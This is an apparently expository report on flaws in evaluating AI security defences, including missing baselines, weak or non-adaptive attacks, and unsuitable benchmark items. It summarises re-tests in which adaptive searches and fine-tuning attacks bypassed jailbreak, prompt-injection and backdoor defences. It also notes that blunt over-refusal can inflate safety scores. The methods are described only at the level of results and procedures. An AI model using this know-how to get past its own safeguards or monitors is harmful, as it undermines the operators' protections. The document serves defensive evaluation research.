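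Tables often leave the detection score for unwatermarked text blank because there is no watermark to detect. *Token-Specific Watermarking with Enhanced Detectability and Semantic Coherence for Large Language Models* (2024), for example, has a table that gives such text a score for predictability but dashes for detection. The missing number is the detector's false positive rate, the share of unwatermarked texts it flags, which is also its chance performance. A detector that flagged 0.1% of all texts at random would catch 0.1% of the watermarked ones. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) detected 63.3% of watermarked answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so 0.1% is the right reference value for that result.

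An unwatermarked control can supply the missing score. Sander and colleagues had a model write solutions to mathematics problems with each of three watermarks and with none. They measured detection as the average −log₁₀ of the p-value, so stronger evidence of a watermark gives a higher score. The watermarked solutions scored between 14 and 33, and the unwatermarked ones scored 0.39. The control also helps check the detector, because p-values for unwatermarked text should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, which would give an average score of 0.43.

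Measuring a false positive rate requires a large test. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, noted that earlier work had checked only about 500 unmarked texts. They ran 100,000 Wikipedia passages through each detector with ten different keys and found far more false positives than the usual formula predicts. The formula assumes that every token is an independent draw, but real text repeats sequences, and a repeated sequence gets the same colours every time. One ordinary passage had a p-value of 10⁻²¹. When they used exact tests and counted each repeated sequence only once, the measured rates matched the predicted ones in almost every setting. Sander and colleagues later checked their own detector on a million passages and found no more false positives than expected.

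A test on 500 texts leaves a lot of doubt about a detector's false positive rate, even if it flags none of them. *TANGO* (2026) describes a watermark for models that write by filling in masked words. Its detector flagged none of 500 natural texts, and the paper correctly gives a 95% upper bound of 0.74%. The chosen threshold should in theory produce about one false positive in 32,000. If a university checked 10,000 honest essays, it would make less than one false accusation on average at the theoretical rate, but 74 at the upper bound.

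The check should also match how people will use the detector. A company might give each customer a separate key to trace texts to accounts, then try every key on a suspicious text. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that for traditional schemes of this kind, the bound on false positives rises with the number of keys. If each key independently flags 0.1% of unmarked texts, at least one of 1,000 keys will flag about 63% of them.

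A developer can also watermark a model by training it to give an agreed answer to a secret set of unusual inputs. A stolen copy should give the same answers. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often watermarked models, stolen copies and models that had never been watermarked gave the agreed answers. These are some of their results for CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes would score 10%. The copies come from one of several stealing methods they tried.

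| Watermark | Unmarked model | Marked model | Stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9.7% | 100.0% | 10.3% |
| Unrelated | 18.6% | 100.0% | 31.8% |
| MEA-Defender | 2.0% | 91.8% | 80.1% |
| DeepTracer | 0.0% | 100.0% | 82.1% |

The stolen copy scores about the same on the Abstract watermark as a model that never had the watermark. With dashes in the first column, though, the watermark would seem to have partly survived the theft.

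In fingerprinting, the owner adds nothing to the model, but measures some characteristic of it and looks for the same characteristic in a suspected copy. The reference value is the similarity between unrelated models, so a poor choice of reference models can make false accusations look rare. *Holmes* (2025) discusses dataset inference, a fingerprinting method that easily misjudges independent models whose training data resembles the owner's. The reference models should therefore include some trained independently on similar data, and they need testing on several sets of inputs. In *SELF* (2025), crafted inputs raised the measured similarity of two unrelated models from 28% to 95% without changing either model.

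The number of unrelated models can also be misleading. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tests fingerprints for five base models, each against 526 to 579 unrelated models. It is clear from the counts that these are the variants of the other four base models. If variants of one base model tend to give the same result, the test is closer to four independent checks than to 500. Large collections are still useful for comparing methods, and *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) sensibly scores the methods in the region where they flag at most 5% of unrelated models. But a 5% false positive rate would be too high for accusing anyone of theft.

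### Values that follow by construction

An assistant without a filter can't wrongly flag a document. A table can list its false positive rate as 0% if a note explains that the value follows from having no filter. Otherwise, readers may think it was measured.

The DeepTracer watermark's 0% on unmarked models is a less obvious example. Yang and colleagues selected the secret inputs partly by discarding any to which an unmarked model already gave the agreed answer. They probably used the same unmarked model for the table, in which case it could only have scored zero. The same selection lowered the scores of three older watermarks on unmarked models from 6.4%, 2.4% and 2.0% to zero.

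Better evidence about false accusations comes from a separate test that Yang and colleagues ran on other models without this watermark, and its results are the ones to quote. The models differed in training data and methods, and some had different watermarks. Their average scores ranged from 0.04% to 7.64%, well below the 20% at which Yang and colleagues would claim ownership.

For a formal privacy guarantee, reading the dash as zero reverses its meaning. Duddu and colleagues give the standard definition. For any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set O of possible outcomes, a training method M must satisfy

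Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ,

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure. An ε of zero would mean almost perfect privacy. Ordinary training has no finite ε, because nothing limits how much one record can change the outcome. A table should therefore print "∞, no guarantee" for the undefended model. Since nobody can calculate a reduction from infinity to 8, it should also give the leakage measured under the same attack with and without the defence.

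Guarantees for image classifiers raise a similar problem. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly after any change up to a given size, called the radius. Randomised smoothing provides such proofs by adding random noise to many copies of an image, classifying each one and taking the most common answer. If that answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no change smaller than

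R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the result. Here σ is the amount of noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, a split of 99% to 1% gives a radius of 0.58, but a split of 60% to 40% gives only 0.06.

An ordinary classifier doesn't vote, so this method certifies nothing for it. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports a more informative baseline than a dash or a constructed zero. Its defence removes most of the noise from each copy before an existing classifier processes it. The matched control uses the same classifier, noise and voting, but no denoiser. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 4% without the denoiser and 33% with the better of its two versions. A classifier trained on noisy images from the start reached 52%, so the denoiser closed about 60% of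 the gap.

The 4% baseline shows how much the denoiser contributes, but not how often an attack would succeed against the original classifier, because an attacker may be unable to change the result for an image that hasn't been proven safe.

### Scores that depend on a setting

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them. It depends on the attack strength, which is how large a change the attacker may make, so an undefended model has a robust accuracy for each strength. Waheed and colleagues measured it while studying whether adversarial training affects attribute inference. The baseline row of their table has dashes for robust accuracy because that row has no attack strength, but a separate column gives the undefended model's score at each strength. These are the figures for census data.

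| Attack strength | Undefended model | Adversarially trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73.9% | 81.2% | 7.3 points |
| 0.03 | 44.3% | 80.1% | 35.9 points |
| 0.06 | 22.7% | 80.0% | 57.3 points |
| 0.10 | 20.9% | 76.0% | 55.1 points |

A reader who looked only at the baseline row might use its only accuracy figure, 82.0% on unaltered data. Adversarial training would then seem to lower accuracy by six points at the highest strength, although it raises accuracy by 55 points.

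A baseline needs a separate score for each setting of the test, such as the strength of the attack or the number of tries, but not for each setting of the defence. For example, Waheed and colleagues trained language models with differential privacy at two values of ε and correctly compared both with the same undefended model.

A dash is harmless in a column that lists settings rather than scores. Fernandez and colleagues use one to mark the rows without a watermark and explain it in the caption. Those rows have a full set of benchmark scores, so readers can see how much the watermark lowers them.

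### A run that nobody did

Waheed and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training makes a model easier to steal. To steal a model, a thief sends it inputs, records its answers and trains a copy on them. Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original agree. The undefended model's row has a dash under fidelity, although a thief can copy an undefended model too.

Fidelity tends to increase with the strength of adversarial training. On census data, for example, it rises from 95.3% at the weakest setting to 98.3% at the strongest. The researchers conclude from this trend that adversarial training often raises fidelity, but comparing defended models with each other doesn't show whether any of them is easier to steal than the undefended one.

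A separate experiment in the same paper does include fidelity for undefended models. It uses the same four datasets to test the effect of removing outliers from the training data. Waheed and colleagues don't compare the two experiments, so the comparison below is this report's own.

| Dataset | Undefended | Weakest adversarial training | Strongest adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 99.12% | 95.30% | 98.34% |
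| LFW (faces) | 94.55% | 87.91% | 99.74% |
| FMNIST (clothing) | 92.89% | 92.42% | 96.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.52% | 83.94% | 86.77% |

Fidelity is lower with the weakest adversarial training on all four datasets, and results are mixed with the strongest. Each figure is an average of ten runs. The Welch intervals exclude zero for the decreases on Census and CIFAR-10 with the weakest training, and for the increases on LFW and FMNIST with the strongest.

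These intervals cover only variation between runs, and the two experiments used different undefended models. On Census, the undefended models' accuracy was 84.6% in the outlier experiment and 82.0% in the other. The corresponding figures were 81.4% and 82.9% on LFW, 83.5% and 85.7% on FMNIST, and 83.7% and 83.3% on CIFAR-10. The borrowed baseline casts doubt on a general rise in fidelity, but establishing a fall would require the missing run on the undefended model, with the same data and attack.

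The LFW result also needs a chance reference. At the strongest setting, the defended model was right only 66% of the time, and its copy agreed with it on 99.7% of faces. That could happen if the model gave nearly every face the same label, and the thief would then have learned very little. Measuring how often the model agrees with a "copy" that always gives the most common label would show whether this happened.

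Borrowing a baseline is even riskier for the paper's other measure, correct fidelity, which Waheed and colleagues define as how often the two models are right when they agree. The outlier table gives the undefended CIFAR-10 model a correct fidelity of 77.7% and a fidelity of 86.5%. Under the stated definition, both models would be right on 67.3% of images. The original was right on 83.7%, so it would have to disagree with the copy on at least 16.4%, but the two disagreed on only 13.5%. The 77.7% must therefore be the share of *all* images on which both were right. The adversarial training table must use the stated definition, because its correct fidelity at the weakest setting is 88.1%, higher than the model's accuracy of 80.9%. Under that definition, the undefended figure is about 90%, so correct fidelity is slightly lower with adversarial training. Comparing the two tables directly would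 make it look ten points higher.

Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) had already done this kind of run in *Careful What You Wish For*, stealing ordinary and adversarially trained models with the same attack and number of queries. Fidelity for models that read photographed house numbers was as follows:

| Queries | Ordinary model | Eight adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.5% | 59.7% to 65.8% |
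| 25,000 | 72.0% | 72.6% to 78.7% |
| 50,000 | 84.8% | 84.6% to 87.4% |

Fidelity was higher after adversarial training in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and the difference in the remaining one was tiny. The gain shrinks as the thief makes more queries, so results at a single query budget would be incomplete. In most cases fidelity rises with training strength and then falls, but stays above the ordinary model's, so the trend across strengths would have been a poor substitute for the baseline here too.

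This is better evidence than a trend without a baseline, but the table has no error bars, and two different training methods have identical results at two of the query budgets, which looks like a copying error. Khaled and colleagues used a form of adversarial training that left accuracy at about 96%, whereas the strongest training in the experiment by Waheed and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 83% to 63%. The effect on theft may therefore depend on how much the training reduces accuracy, and neither experiment isolates that factor.

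### Baselines at zero or at the limit

A baseline score measured as zero belongs in the table, but the defended model's score can't be divided by it. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues measured these certified accuracies for the better version of their denoiser.

| Radius | No denoiser | With denoiser | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 33% | 725% |
| 0.75 | 2% | 20% | 900% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 14% | Undefined |
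| 1.25 | 0% | 11% | Undefined |
| 1.5 | 0% | 6% | Undefined |

The relative gain can be calculated at only two radii. Averaging those two gains would give an improvement of more than 800% and leave out the three radii where certified accuracy is lowest. Both gains are also unreliable, because a baseline printed as 2% could be anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%. Salman and colleagues give the absolute levels instead, so readers can see that the defence certifies a third of images at a small radius and very few at a large one.

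An increase is hard to detect when the baseline is already near its maximum. Fidelity for the undefended census model was 99.1%, so a defence could have raised it by at most 0.9 points. Finding no increase there is weak evidence that the defence doesn't help thieves.

An undefended model can also be at the limit because the attack is weak. Waheed and colleagues ran two versions of a membership inference attack on a model that they had deliberately overfitted. The version that used fewer resources was right 50.4% of the time, and the other 60.7%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a privacy defence tested with the first version would have had almost nothing to reduce.

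## Re-tests that change the attack

A weak attack leaves a defence with little to reduce, but it can also make the defence look much stronger than it is. Researchers usually report running "the same attack" on the defended and undefended models, which can mean two things. A fixed attack uses the same inputs on both models. In a re-optimised attack, the attacker starts afresh against each model, with the same number of tries or the same amount of computing time, and usually ends up with different inputs.

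### Same inputs or same effort

Suppose the tester of the invented document filter drafted a thousand hidden instructions, tried them on the assistant without the filter and kept the 200 that looked most promising. These instructions succeed partly because they happen to suit that particular assistant, so almost any change to it would lower their success rate. In the jailbreak experiments by Chang and colleagues, a new pretraining run made about four in ten of the most reliable prompts less reliable, with no defence added.

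The tester can check for this by also developing instructions against the filtered assistant, then trying both sets on both systems. The results might look like this:

| Instructions developed against | ASR without the filter | ASR with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant without the filter | 40% | 10% |
| Assistant with the filter | 12% | 36% |

The top row, the fixed attack, shows a reduction of 30 points. By the same logic, the bottom row would show that the filter triples the risk. Each row favours the system the attacker didn't practise on. At equal effort, the figures are 40% without the filter and 36% with it, so the filter's benefit is about four points.

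A re-optimised attack isn't necessarily adaptive, because rerunning a standard procedure against the filtered assistant requires no knowledge of the filter. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says an adaptive attack must also target the defence in its final form, so a developer who modifies the defence needs a new attack. The paper also recommends scoring each input by the best attack against it. If two attacks fool a classifier on different halves of the images, a table with a row for each attack will show 50% accuracy twice, but accuracy against someone who can use both is zero.

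### Benefits that shrank

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested thirteen published defences, twelve for image classifiers and one for speech recognition. Almost all the original evaluations had included some kind of adaptive attack. The new attacks still got past all thirteen defences and reduced most of them to about the level of an undefended model.

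One of the thirteen, Mixup Inference, blends each image with others before classifying it. Without this blending, the underlying model classified 42.5% of attacked images correctly.

| Attack | Accuracy with Mixup Inference | Gain over no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the defence | 63.4% | 20.9 points |
| The developers' own adaptive attack | About 57% | About 14.5 points |
| Re-test | 43.9% | 1.4 points |

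Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack when combined with adversarial training, but 0.16% on re-test. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that it makes adversarial training worse. The speech defence kept a small benefit. The attacker had to alter recordings by a median of 46 units with the defence and 41 without it, on a scale of 65,536.

Defences for language models have done little better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported an ASR near zero for most of them, and the re-test found an ASR above 90% for most. For several of the prompt injection defences, the researchers ran both a fixed attack and an automated search of up to 800 queries per scenario, with and without the defence. The table gives some of the results. Spotlighting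 marks which text the model should trust, MELON compares the assistant's actions with those in a second run without the user's request, and PIGuard is a detector.

| Model | Defence | Utility | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
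| GPT-5 Mini | None | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 76% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini | MELON | 66% | 0% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% |

On Gemini, MELON stops every fixed attack but only about one in nine of the attacks the search can find. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack fails even without a defence, so it can't show whether any defence helps.

Two results held up better. PIGuard reduced the search's success by 26 to 39 points on all four models in the experiment, but it also cost a lot of utility. On three of those models, permanently switching off a random share of tasks until utility fell as far would have cut ASR at least as much. (This is a rough comparison, because the utility scores cover more tasks than the attack scores.)

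Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini is a better exception. It lowered ASR by 28 points with no loss of utility, and with 80 scenarios the 95% interval is roughly 13 to 43 points. Nasr and colleagues write that defences of this type offer no improvement over the undefended model, which fits their other results but not this one. They also believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini with any defence. That may well be right, especially since they report high variance between searches, but they didn't test it.

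### Results that depended on small details

A small change to an attack can overturn a result. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined RepNoise and TAR, two defences meant to survive fine-tuning by an attacker who has the model's weights. For RepNoise, they used the original code, settings and released model, and changed only the order of the attacker's training examples, shuffling them with five seeds. The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, so the original report was accurate. But at two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as an undefended one after the same fine-tuning. The three-seed rerun of RepNoise described earlier is consistent with this finding.

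TAR is meant to stop a model from regaining hazardous knowledge of biology. The test is a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores about 25%. In the original evaluation, two fine-tuning attacks failed completely and a third raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated each attack with five seeds, the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. With an early version of TAR, putting the questions in the model's usual chat format and grading its full written answers raised the score above 45% without any fine-tuning.

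TAR's developers had tested it against 28 attacks and reported the mean success rate. Twenty of those attacks were variations of fine-tuning on one dataset, and only two used the form of fine-tuning that both groups found to bypass the defence. A mean like this depends on how many weak variants the tester includes, so adding another 28 attacks that fail would halve it without making the model any safer. An attacker needs only one method that works, so a report should give the worst result beside the mean.

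### Benefit as a curve

Even a well-run test can mislead if it uses only one attack strength. For example, differentially private training stopped a small backdoor attack but not a large one. The table gives the full ASR results from Waheed and colleagues, averaged over five runs.

| Poisoned records | Undefended | Private training, ε = 8 | Private training, ε = 1 | Reduction at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
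| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 16 points |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 97 points |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 50 points |
| 3,367 | 100.0% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 1 point |

Setting ε = 1 lowered accuracy by about six to eight points at every attack strength, so against the largest attack the developer would lose that accuracy without any benefit.

Private training limits the influence of each record, but the effects of many records that push the model the same way can still add up. For a group of k records, the factor e^ε in the definition given earlier becomes e^(kε). At ε = 1, if a trigger would work 1% of the time by accident, five poisoned records are enough for the bound to allow the trigger to work every time. Only an experiment could show that the protection lasts far longer than the bound guarantees, beyond 67 records, and is mostly gone by 3,367.

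With ONION, the defence that deletes out-of-place words, ASR stays between 6.8% and 8.3% as the number of records rises from 6 to 3,367. Private training has a lower ASR than ONION at 67 records, 2.0% against 8.0%, but a far higher one at 3,367. Every attack used the same trigger, so ONION was re-tested only against changes in the number of records.

A curve can also level off because one method of attack has reached its limit. The Ensemble Diversity defence had a reported accuracy of 48% under a ten-step attack. When Tramèr and colleagues re-tested it, larger steps lowered this to 26%, 50 steps to 20% and 250 steps to 10%. Further steps made no difference, but repeating the attack and adding one of a different kind brought accuracy down to zero. A tester who had only added steps might have concluded that the defence protects one image in ten.

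In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) plotted curves for both defended and undefended models. They applied six defences to each of four models with public weights, then fine-tuned every defended and undefended version on the same harmful examples at three learning rates. At 21 points during fine-tuning, a judge scored answers to 1,000 harmful prompts from 0 (no use to the person asking) to 1.

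All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with, by 0.37 on average. The same increase could have occurred even if each defence had halved the damage, so the defences' benefit is the gap between the defended and undefended curves. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528, so almost none of the benefit remained.

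One combination held up, the model Zephyr with a defence called VAA, which never scored above 0.069 at any learning rate. But VAA had lowered Zephyr's score on ordinary multiple-choice questions from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began, and nobody knows whether the defence would hold up under longer training.

Zloczower and colleagues used one seed per run and deliberately didn't tailor the attack to any defence, so a real attacker might do better. The early parts of their curves come from runs scheduled for the full three passes through the data, and an attacker who planned a short run from the start might need less training to do the same damage. Ideally, each point on an effort curve would come from an attack planned for that amount of training.

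A stronger attack may also succeed more often only because it gets more tries. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3–19.0% within 15 rounds, during which the attacker could respond to earlier failures. Fifteen independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time without any learning, so a matched control for adaptation would be fifteen independent first attempts.

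### Claims with a stated limit

An effort curve means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Knowing how the defence works can by itself make an attack much more successful. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in every scenario without a defence and in 76% with MELON. When the attacker knew how MELON works, it succeeded in 95%. MELON's benefit is therefore 24 percentage points against an attacker who doesn't know how it works and five against one who does.

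A developer may reasonably claim protection against only the weaker attacker. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine image defences to see whether defences that fail against an attacker with full access to the model might still work against a more limited one. Qi and colleagues suggest following the example of security ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and people understand that the safe can still be opened.

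A rating like this requires giving the attacker the same budget against the defended and undefended systems, including time for tuning. The tester should measure that budget in a unit that suits the attack, such as queries, training steps, poisoned records or hours of expert work, then double it and see whether success still rises. If it does, the tester should report that success had not levelled off. A fair summary for private training would be "At ε = 1, backdoor success fell from 98.9% to 2.0% with 67 poisoned records, but the protection was halved at 673 records and absent at 3,367." For Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, it would be "An automated search of up to 800 queries succeeded in 47% of scenarios, compared with 75% without the defence."

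### The case for fixed tests

Fixed tests take little money or skill. A developer who changes a filter every week can't hire experts to attack every version, but can run the same 200 documents overnight. Two teams that run the same inputs can also compare their results, whereas the results of re-tests depend on who does the attacking. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated and need tuning for each defence, and Nasr and colleagues caution that their own scores aren't necessarily comparable across defences.

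Many attackers are unsophisticated. If most people attacking an assistant copy a published template, the assistant's operator will see a benefit close to MELON's reduction from 30% to 0% on Gemini, at least until the attackers change templates. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have practical value against such attacks.

These are good reasons to keep fixed tests and to label them as evidence about known attacks, but they don't justify a general claim of robustness. A fixed test is most conclusive when the defence fails it, because no stronger attack is then needed.

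### What a re-test leaves open

When an attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attacker may have missed something. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". In their results, the automated search and participants in a public competition both attacked 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while in every scenario at least one participant did.

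The competition also shows how hard it is to equalise human effort. For five defences, the organisers set the same task with and without the defence on several models. The share of successful submissions was higher with the defence in 17 of 30 comparisons, lower in 10 and equal in 3. These results don't establish that the defences help attackers, because participants differed in skill and chose how often to try, and the prizes encouraged them to keep shortening prompts that already worked. MELON did better than the other defences. The success rate was lower with MELON on five of six models, including a fall from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini.

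A defence may still be useful when an attack succeeds, because it may make the attack take more effort. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 without a defence to 46 with PIGuard. That median leaves out the 29% of scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so the typical increase is larger. The extra 33 queries hardly matter to an attacker with an automated script, but they could matter a great deal if the operator suspends accounts after ten suspicious requests.

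These re-tests also don't show what share of all defences would fail. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences but left out systems that plan their actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attack was certain to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Those systems are defences too, though they suit fewer tasks and lose noticeable utility.

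## Audits of the datasets used to show a benefit

Even a strong attack can give a misleading result if the test items are unsuitable. Some items may carry no risk, and the way the tester picked the others may guarantee that the defence appears to help.

### Harmless questions in a harmful set

The 160 supposedly harmful requests mentioned earlier come from a jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues, who wrote ten requests for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. Even without a jailbreak, Llama 2 7B complied with 31% of them and Vicuna 7B with 52%. In categories such as adult content, the rates were 80% to 94%. Rates that high suggest either that the models are very unsafe or that the requests don't warrant refusal.

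Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They rated one as a clear violation, seven as borderline and two as acceptable. Eight of the ten begin with "Can you" or "Could you", so a model can truthfully say yes without writing any campaign material. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation and answered three of the others by asking for details. Chu and colleagues had reported an attack success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but one clear violation is far too few to support a claim about political misuse.

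Harmless items affect the scores of both systems. If they make up a share w of the set, then

reported reduction = (1 − w) × reduction on harmful items + w × reduction on harmless items.

The second term counts over-refusal as safety. Suppose 40 of 160 requests are harmless, and compare a precise defence with a blunt one.

| System | Harmful requests answered (of 120) | Harmless requests answered (of 40) | Reported ASR |
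|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24 | 40 | 40% |
| Precise defence | 6 | 40 | 29% |
| Blunt defence | 24 | 10 | 21% |

The precise defence stops three quarters of the harmful answers, but its attack success rate (ASR) stays high because of the harmless items. The blunt defence gets a better score even though it stops none of the harmful answers.

Items can also be harmful in ways that have little to do with the stated risk. In Larsen's set of 876 requests, a keyword search found 112 for copyrighted text, with a compliance rate of 45.9%. Those requests account for nearly six points of the overall compliance rate, and a defence that only taught a model to withhold copyrighted text could eliminate those points. That would help publishers but not someone worried about weapons, so the results need to be broken down by category.

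Before anyone sees the scores, people should label each item as clearly harmful, borderline or harmless under a written definition of the risk. Beyer and colleagues recommend using only requests that most developers would want a model to refuse. They point out that even the widely used AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places. The tester can keep the borderline items and report the ASR with and without them. An old, flawed set is still useful for comparison with published scores, as long as the main claim is based on the valid items.

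A rule for removing items should depend on the item, not on how the defence performed on it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, dropped 66 of 299 ordinary tasks because the supplied text lacked something needed to do them, such as an image the task referred to, so no system could have done them properly. Dropping the tasks that only the defended system failed would have made the defence look better than it was.

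### Prompts that failed once

Safety datasets are often subsets of larger ones, and Beyer and colleagues list a focus on harder examples among the usual reasons. A tester might run a large collection through the undefended model once and keep every prompt that made it fail. The undefended model's failure rate on the kept prompts is then 100% only because the tester discarded the rest. If the tester uses that 100% as the baseline, running the same model again without a defence will appear to show a benefit.

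To see how large the false benefit is, let p be the chance that a prompt makes the undefended model fail on any one run. A prompt enters the set with probability p, and on a rerun it fails with probability p again. The expected failure rate of the kept prompts on a rerun is therefore

E[p × p] / E[p] = E[p²] / E[p],

where E means the average over the original collection. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, E[p²] is 1/3 and E[p] is 1/2, so the rerun rate is 2/3. Rerunning the same model with no defence would appear to cut failures from 100% to 67%, a gain of 33 points. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

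The formula can also be written as E[p] + Var(p)/E[p], where Var(p) is the variance of p between prompts. The false gain is therefore largest when p varies least between prompts, as these four collections with the same average p show.

| Chance of failure on one run | Average, all prompts | Rerun of kept prompts | Apparent gain from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for half the prompts, 100% for half | 50% | 100% | 0 points |
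| 10% for half, 90% for half | 50% | 82% | 18 points |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 67% | 33 points |
| 50% for every prompt | 50% | 50% | 50 points |

Searching harder for failures makes the problem worse. If the tester runs each prompt ten times and keeps any that failed at least once, the kept prompts in the evenly spread case fail only 54% of the time when rerun. Keeping only prompts that failed five times out of five raises this rate to 86%, which still leaves a false gain of 14 points.

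Real prompts behave like this. For example, Larsen reports three especially unstable requests that got full compliance in 7, 8 and 3 of 20 answers. If a tester drew one answer to each and kept the requests that succeeded, the formula gives a rerun rate of 34%. Most requests are much more stable, so the false gain over a whole dataset would be smaller, but unstable requests are the ones that can enter the set because the model happened to comply once.

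The remedy is to select prompts using one half of the samples and score them using the other. Chang and colleagues did this when they measured how well the prompts that most often broke one model also worked on another. Of the 20 answers to each prompt, they used 10 to pick the most successful tenth of the prompts (322) and the other 10 to calculate the first model's score. Using the same answers for both steps would have inflated that score through luck and made the 7% drop between pretraining runs look larger.

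For a defence, this means rerunning the undefended model on the selected prompts and comparing the defended model with that run. The rerun removes the effect of luck in the selection, but the set still consists of prompts on which the undefended model is especially likely to fail. Suppose the "defence" is a different model that is no safer on average and fails on unrelated prompts. In the evenly spread case, it would fail on 50% of the kept prompts, compared with 67% for the original. It would fail more often than the original on the discarded prompts, so only a test of both models on the full collection would show that nothing had improved.

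### Tuning and testing on the same items

Keeping the best of several versions of a defence inflates its score, just as keeping the best of several seeds does. If twelve versions of a filter each stop 90% of attacks, and each is tested on a separate set of 100 documents, the best score will be about 95% on average, but that version will score about 90% on new documents.

Shkolnikov reports scores from before and after this step for a defence against prompt injection. One part of the defence rewrites untrusted text as plain statements without commands, and another labels each passage with its level of trust. An automated search tried about a dozen versions of the instructions for these parts. The chosen version resisted 98.3% of attacks on the items used for selection. On fresh items, which Shkolnikov scored only once, it resisted 94%, compared with 27% for the undefended model. The share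 of attacks that got through the defence was therefore 6% on the fresh items, up from 1.7% on the selection items.

Shkolnikov warns that the scoring also differed, so the gap of about four points doesn't measure the effect of tuning. The 98.3% comes from a search for the words that the attacker demanded, and the 94% from a judge model that looked for genuine obedience. A word search on the fresh items gives 85%. If the two searches worked the same way, the like-for-like drop is about 13 points. Tuning may not account for all of that drop, because the fresh items included attack templates from another benchmark.

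The choice of items had an even larger effect on measured utility. On the selection items, the defended system scored 22% to 34% higher than the undefended one, because some items required crediting a fact to the web page it came from, which the undefended system couldn't do at all. On 30 fresh, ordinary tasks, the defended system got 22 right and the undefended system got 23, a drop of about 4%.

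Keeping test items separate from training items doesn't help much if both have the same style. HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests, includes a target reply for each request, and almost all the targets begin with "Sure, here". Beyer and colleagues measured how likely various models were to begin that way when asked for a harmless blog post about a software library. Several models with extra safety training were extremely unlikely to do so, probably because their training had used similar replies. An attack that tries to force that opening could fail against such a model even if a different opening would work.

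Beyer and colleagues want datasets to have fixed, separate training and test sets. Shkolnikov checked candidate versions on attacks structured differently from those used in tuning, such as instructions in another language or inside a table, and rejected any version that did noticeably worse on them.

### Detectors that recognise the source

A random split also fails when each dataset has its own recognisable style. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors to spot malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a detector built on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing and trained on the others, the AUC fell to 0.912. This means the share of pairs in which the detector ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious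 one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. One of the harmless sets consists of emails from the company Enron. A detector that learns to recognise Enron emails will classify all of them correctly without learning anything about attacks. The features that identify a dataset were easy to learn, since a separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

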